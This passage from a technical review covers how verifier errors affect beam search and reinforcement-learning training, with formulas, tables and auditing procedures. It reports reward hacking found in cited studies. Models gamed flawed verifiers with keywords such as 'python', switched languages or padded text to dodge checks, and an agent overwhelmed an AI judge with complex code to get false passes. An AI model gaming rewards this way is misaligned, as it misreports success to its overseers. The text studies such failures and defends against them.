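Search fell behind even though it generated eight candidates at each step for every path it kept. In value-guided search with eight beams and 64 candidates, 77–89% of the failures occurred because the search discarded every valid path. In the rest, the model failed to generate a valid path at some step.

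Coverage favours independent sampling because it gives full credit for one right answer among 32, even if no verifier could pick it out. Cinquin and colleagues compared systems that return a single answer, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its PRM on 23 sets of maths problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% and beam search with four beams averaged about 72%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Beam search generated considerably more text.

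Other results look better for beam search but use a weaker baseline. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. With a PRM, four beams raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single sampled answer. With the model's own confidence in the text (perplexity) as the score, four beams made no difference for one model and lowered accuracy by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. The choice of scorer clearly matters, but the test did not include best-of-N, so it cannot show that searching step by step produced the gains.

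Dalal and colleagues also propose a formula for the largest useful number of candidates per step:

n = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²))

Here Δ is the gap in true quality between correct and incorrect paths, and σ is the standard deviation of the scoring error. A gap of 2.33 standard deviations gives 16 candidates, or four beams with four continuations each. The experiments did not measure Δ or σ, so they fit the formula only loosely.

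The formula also assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many the model writes. If a fixed share is correct, equal Gaussian errors give a concave ROC curve, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate cannot be worse than choosing at random. The losses with perplexity therefore probably have another cause, such as fluent but wrong steps scoring well.

All of these tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Newer models that often correct their own mistakes may recover from a bad step more easily.

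### Choosing how many paths to keep

A developer should first compare beam search with best-of-N using the same amount of compute, since best-of-N is simpler and often does as well. Dalal and colleagues suggest a small pilot comparing two beams with one. They also suggest checking the gap between the top two scores, which requires no labels. With perplexity scores on biology questions, this gap was below 0.1 in 44% of selections. A small gap suggests the scorer can barely separate the candidates, but a large gap does not show that the top-scoring one is right.

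The cutoff should be lenient at **early steps**. With 16 candidates per step, a search could keep eight paths for the first seven steps, four for the next seven and two for the last six. It would still score 320 candidates in total, but each early path would get only two continuations. We infer this schedule from the weaker correlations at early steps, and none of these studies tested it.

Keeping the total risk of losing every correct path below about 10% over 20 steps requires an average wrongful pruning rate of about 0.5% per step. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low at a single depth, a developer would need about 600 searches with no wrongful pruning, so they would probably have to pool data from neighbouring steps.

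Yu and colleagues tested softened selection, in which a higher score makes a path more likely to survive but doesn't guarantee it. The share of selections that kept a valid path rose by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K, 3 to 6 on MATH and up to 12 on difficulty levels missing from the training data. They did not measure whether this led to more correct final answers.

Stricter early pruning can also make sense, because it saves computation. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a search that scores each step after its first few words or symbols and drops the weakest candidates before the model finishes writing them. A developer using it should check how many correct paths it discards.

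**Diversity among beams** has the most direct experimental support. Joo and Klabjan choose the set of paths with the highest value of

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities between all pairs)

where B sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum counts each pair in both orders and each path's similarity of 1 with itself. Suppose B is 0.1. Two nearly identical paths scoring 0.90 and 0.89 have a value of 1.79 − 0.20, or 1.59. Two unrelated paths scoring 0.90 and 0.85 have a value of 1.75 − 0.14, or 1.61, so the search keeps the unrelated pair.

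They tested this with two small models and one PRM. In eight comparisons on GSM8K and MATH-500, the method changed accuracy by −0.2 to +4.4 points relative to plain beam search. It beat best-of-N in all eight, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. At the smaller search size, it added less than 1% to the running time.

Accounting for the scorer's uncertainty may also help. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports 90.5% coverage with 16 samples on GSM8K, compared with 85.8% for ordinary value-guided search. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that losses can build up more slowly when a search accounts for uncertainty.

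**Late steps** can have a stricter cutoff if measurements confirm that the scores have become more reliable. Cinquin and colleagues' results support this indirectly. Monte Carlo tree search, which completes paths and relies only on the scores of finished answers, had the best average rank of the search methods they tested. They did not test a cutoff that tightens with depth.

A search can also recover from a pruning mistake if it can go back. Rohatgi and colleagues' method returns to an earlier step with a probability that depends on the scores. They prove that if finished answers can be checked exactly, the method can avoid accumulating errors even when scores for partial answers are off by a constant factor. The method did better than simpler sampling methods on small tasks such as completing strings of brackets, but generally needed more computation.

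**The finished answer** needs a check independent of the scorer that guided the search, such as software tests or a proof checker. This advice is an inference from how shared errors work, and the studies did not compare final checks. To set the final threshold, a developer should label answers from complete searches and account for the number of finished candidates, as in best-of-N.

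## How should thresholds be set for long reinforcement-learning runs?

Reinforcement learning, unlike search, changes the model after every batch, so a tail precision measured before the run describes only the initial model.

Training changes the model's outputs partly by making some kinds it already wrote more common. We can forecast the effect of this shift reasonably well from a labelled pool of the starting model's outputs. But training can also make some outputs common that were far too rare to appear in the pool, and the pool gives no information about those.

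### More weight on existing outputs

Many training methods maximize the expected proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. A small β means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimization, the reverse of β's role in softened selection. For each prompt, the best solution to this problem is

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the output's proxy score and ∝ means "proportional to".

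With a pass/fail reward, r is 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for the rest, so the probability of each passing output relative to any failing one is multiplied by the same factor, e^(1/β). Dorner and colleagues prove that as β goes to zero, this solution approaches rejection sampling at the same threshold. Its accuracy therefore approaches the verifier's tail precision on the starting model's outputs.

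The verifier in the earlier example of 1,000 answers passed 24% of outputs, with a precision of 67%. At β = 1, the formula puts the trained model's pass rate at 46% and its accuracy at 34%. These rise to 70% and 48% at β = 0.5, and to 98% and 65% at β = 0.2. Reducing β further can add at most two percentage points of accuracy. On a prompt where every passing output is wrong, accuracy instead falls towards zero as β decreases.

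The result may explain why fine-tuning a model to match its own rejection-sampling outputs can compete with reinforcement learning on the same reward, as Xiong and colleagues found.

The limit assumes a penalty that shrinks but never disappears. With no penalty, every mixture of passing outputs earns the full reward, even one made up entirely of false passes. Which passing outputs become common then depends on the algorithm and on what is easy to learn. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours wrongly rewarded responses over correct ones that earn the same reward.

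### Errors about the best outputs and the worst

Zhang and colleagues study the same solution with numerical scores. They measure an output's true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with the starting model's outputs spread evenly along it. The proxy is a function f that may put outputs in the wrong order but also leaves the scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their theorem has two parts. The KL divergence depends only on β, so it is the same for a perfect proxy and a useless one. The trained model's win rate, meaning the chance that its output beats a random output from the starting model, is

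∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an output with score u. The exponential gives most of the weight to high scores. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores supplies 63% of the trained model's outputs, and the bottom tenth supplies less than 0.01%.

The table applies the formula to a perfect proxy and to two faulty ones, one that ranks the worse half of outputs in reverse and one that does so for the better half.

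| β | KL divergence | Win rate, perfect proxy | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.016 | 3.1 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

The two faulty proxies perform similarly under light optimization, but under strong optimization one is almost as good as a perfect proxy and the other is barely better than no training. Zhang and colleagues also find that a proxy that ranks only the best tenth of outputs correctly achieves a close-to-optimal win rate at moderate KL.

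The theorem assumes that outputs of equal quality always get equal scores, so it leaves out random scoring error. It also covers only the reweighting of existing outputs, so it does not apply when training finds new ones.

If errors among the highest-scoring outputs do the most harm, making a proxy more accurate there should improve the models trained on it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing two responses and adding criteria that distinguished them. The responses came from either a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or a better one (Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose responses they call "great"). They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the rubric scores, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B.

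| Rubric refined with | Accuracy on high-quality pairs | Accuracy on low-quality pairs | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

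(Accuracy can fall below 50% because ties count as errors.)

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the most informative. The rubric from the great pair was more accurate on high-quality responses and less accurate on low-quality ones, and the model trained with it was better. The last row fits the theory less well, because diversity improved the trained model while accuracy on high-quality pairs fell. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the gains could be smaller with an independent judge.

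In longer runs on health and finance, models trained on unrefined rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on the diverse rubrics declined much later.

### Comparing training with best-of-N

KL divergence can also measure how hard a search selects. The winner of best-of-N has a quantile density of N·u^(N−1), and the KL divergence of that density from a flat one is

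ln N − (N − 1)/N

Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the original model, or less if scores tie. By the same calculation, a KL divergence of 10 corresponds to best-of-60,000. A developer who has labelled 256 answers per prompt has therefore tested much less selection than a training run with a KL divergence of 10 might apply.

The comparison is only a rough guide, because KL divergence is an average over outputs. Best-of-64 can make any answer at most 64 times as likely, but training has no such limit. Suppose a flawed answer starts with a probability of one in ten million, and training raises it to 20% without changing the relative probabilities of the other answers. The KL divergence is only 2.7, less than for best-of-64, but the answer is two million times as likely as before.

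KL also counts changes unrelated to quality. If a model starts one answer in 22,000 with "Certainly!" and training makes it always do so, the KL divergence is 10 even if the rest of each answer is unaffected. The amount of KL needed for a given improvement also varies with the proxy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that models trained with more accurate reward models typically reached the same true reward at a lower KL.

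### When training finds new outputs

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%.

Nearly all of the fall came from missing answers. The share of responses containing the required answer line fell from 90% before training to 11% afterwards. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, but the system cut responses off at 256 tokens (words or parts of words), so long responses often ended before the answer. Of the roughly 35 responses that still gave an answer, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training. Because the proxy had no term for correctness, the study shows how a proxy can fail but gives little evidence about how often better proxies do. It also shows the value of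 simple checks, since counting the responses with an answer line would have exposed the problem.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used a more plausible proxy and an exact measure of true reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security policy allows or blocks an AI agent's action. Each policy is a small program with ten input features, such as the user's role, so a computer can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The true reward is high for explanations that cite those features and no others.

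One proxy checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, its score was 0.94, but true reward had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Training on the exact reward instead raised true reward to 0.87. In all ten replication runs with other models and settings, the proxy did worse than the exact reward, but the gap exceeded two standard errors in only seven, and its size varied too much to predict.

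Real AI judges can fail in the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76–82% of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. Training on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised the model's score on HealthBench, a separate test, until step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of that gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

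### Random errors and repeatable errors

Much of the research on noisy verifiers uses the GRPO algorithm. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with a verifier that errs at random, at fixed rates. The average advantage of correct answers over incorrect ones is then

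(T − F) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If T is greater than F, correct answers keep gaining until accuracy reaches 100%, and the noise affects only the speed. If T is less than F, accuracy falls to zero. In tests on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy did switch from rising to falling where the theory predicts.

Whether errors repeat explains the apparent contradiction with Dorner and colleagues, whose limit in the earlier example was 67%. If a verifier passes each wrong answer 10% of the time at random, wrong answers earn an average of 0.1 and correct ones 0.8, so training moves towards correct answers. If the same 10% of wrong answers pass every time, those answers earn 1.0, as much as any correct one, so training does not select against them. The base rate, T, F and precision are the same in both cases.

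Experiments with random errors are accordingly reassuring. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* reports that randomly flipping 10% of verdicts had no measurable effect on GRPO, although it did a lot of harm to best-of-32. That test used a 1-billion-parameter model and two training runs. It is also unclear whether random false positives are more harmful than random false negatives. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a GSM8K experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which the false negatives did more damage.

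Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested repeatable errors. They trained two models on decimal sums that the models initially got right about 20% of the time. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose to about 90%. They then added one repeatable error at a time:

| The verifier's error | Type | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | False negative | Delay |
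| Rejects correct answers written in English | False negative | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | False positive | Plateau at lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | False positive | Plateau at lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | False positive | Collapse to nearly zero |

Models can learn to avoid false negatives. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. False positives, however, stop the learning by giving nearly every answer the same reward. With the verifier that accepted near misses, this happened after about step 50, by which point F had risen to almost 100%.

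The two keywords had different effects because the model wrote different things alongside them. After "certainly", it usually worked through the problem normally, while with "python" it wrote imitation code and invented a result. A keyword did the most harm when it was already common in the starting model's outputs and the outputs containing it were worse than average.

A low initial F therefore doesn't guarantee a good trained model. When Egashira and colleagues restricted accepted near misses to one side of the correct number, the initial F fell but the trained models were worse. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that how often a model runs into a judge's flaw is a better predictor of which flaw it will exploit than the judge's accuracy or F alone.

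*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also argues that random noise is a poor model of rule-based verifiers, because they give the same output the same verdict every time. With truly noisy data, two techniques for stabilizing training did no better than plain GRPO.

### Why a very strict threshold can slow learning

If errors at high precision are so rare, it might seem best to reward only the outputs above a very strict threshold. But a group of answers that all fail gives GRPO nothing to compare, and so does a group that all pass. With groups of eight independent answers, the share of groups containing both outcomes depends on the pass rate:

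| Pass rate | Groups with both passes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Arunkumar and colleagues had this problem with a verifier that was too lenient. It checked only whether the model gave the right allow-or-block decision and soon passed everything, and 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal.

Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the training time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance over the starting model's outputs. If that variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold, however accurate the reward is.

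To test this, researchers used a strong reward model as the true reward and made a perfectly accurate copy, which ranked every output identically but gave more similar scores. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the copy improved much more slowly than with proxies that ordered only 59–66% of its output pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. Best-of-N avoids this trade-off because it uses only the order of the scores.

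Shang and colleagues explain that a strict threshold can also help the model reach excellent outputs sooner, even though it gives mediocre outputs an inaccurately low reward. If mediocre outputs are much more common than excellent ones and earn a decent reward, training concentrates on them first and can stall there.

One experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each sometimes taught the model only the easy one, while rewarding only full success taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes worked well. In some other cases, half credit worked and rewarding only full success failed, so neither scheme is always better.

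Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong rewards for very improbable outputs have a negligible effect. But the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is weak for a long run.

A developer with a numerical score can train on all thresholds at once instead of choosing one, as Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) do in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. Each threshold carries the same amount of credit, which is split equally among the outputs that score above it. If three outputs score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, all three share the first 0.2 of credit, the top two share the next 0.3, and the top one gets the last 0.4. Their credits are about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62.

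The method learned to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where standard methods failed. It gives extra weight to rare high scores, presumably including false ones, so it needs a proxy with good tail precision.

### Checking precision during the run

A developer could combine these findings as follows:

1. Before training, label some of the starting model's high-scoring outputs. Also score deliberately bad outputs, such as padded or unfinished ones, and fix the proxy if they do well.
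2. Choose a minimum acceptable precision. It must be above the base rate, because precision exceeds the base rate only when T exceeds F.
3. Start with a threshold that passes roughly 10% to 90% of outputs on most prompts. Exclude half-correct outputs if fully correct ones are common enough to learn from.
4. At regular checkpoints, generate fresh outputs with the current model on prompts kept out of training. Use a check independent of the proxy to label a random sample of all outputs and a larger share of the top-scoring ones.
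5. If precision falls below the minimum but the highest-scoring outputs still meet it, raise the threshold, provided that enough outputs pass. If the highest-scoring outputs are themselves the problem, repair the proxy.
6. If neither change works, stop and go back to the checkpoint with the best labelled accuracy.

The random sample in step 4 gives the current base rate, which shows whether the proxy still favours correct outputs. At one checkpoint, 59 independent labels without an error support a precision of at least 95%, with a 5% risk of being wrong. If ten checkpoints share that risk, each needs 104 such labels.

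Fresh labels are hard to replace. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* identifies conditions under which the information available during training cannot distinguish correct responses from wrongly rewarded ones.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately. For step 1, Arunkumar and colleagues scored constructed explanations before training and recorded how often each proxy scored the worse explanation higher and whether its scores tended to be too high. These measurements predicted the kind of failure but not its size.

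Egashira and colleagues ran the closest test of step 4, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step mostly eliminated the plateaus but only slowed the collapse caused by "python". Preventing that collapse required using it on every second step. Even every tenth step takes far more labels than an audit, since a 500-step run with 256 outputs per step would need 12,800. The labels also served as rewards, so the experiment does not show that auditing alone would have caught the problem in time.

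Repairing a flawed reward can work. The *Gaia2* paper (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent learned during training to insert increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the AI judge and led to false passes. Adding a style check stopped this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates part of the reward model after every training step, using the language model's internal states. The method raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5 to 8 percentage points without new labels. But it treats the highest-scoring answer in each group as the better one, so it could reinforce a false high score.

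Stopping the HealthBench run at step 200 would have kept the whole gain, but the developers could know that only because they had an outside test. None of these studies raised a threshold during a run in response to a drop in measured precision, and none tested the whole procedure.
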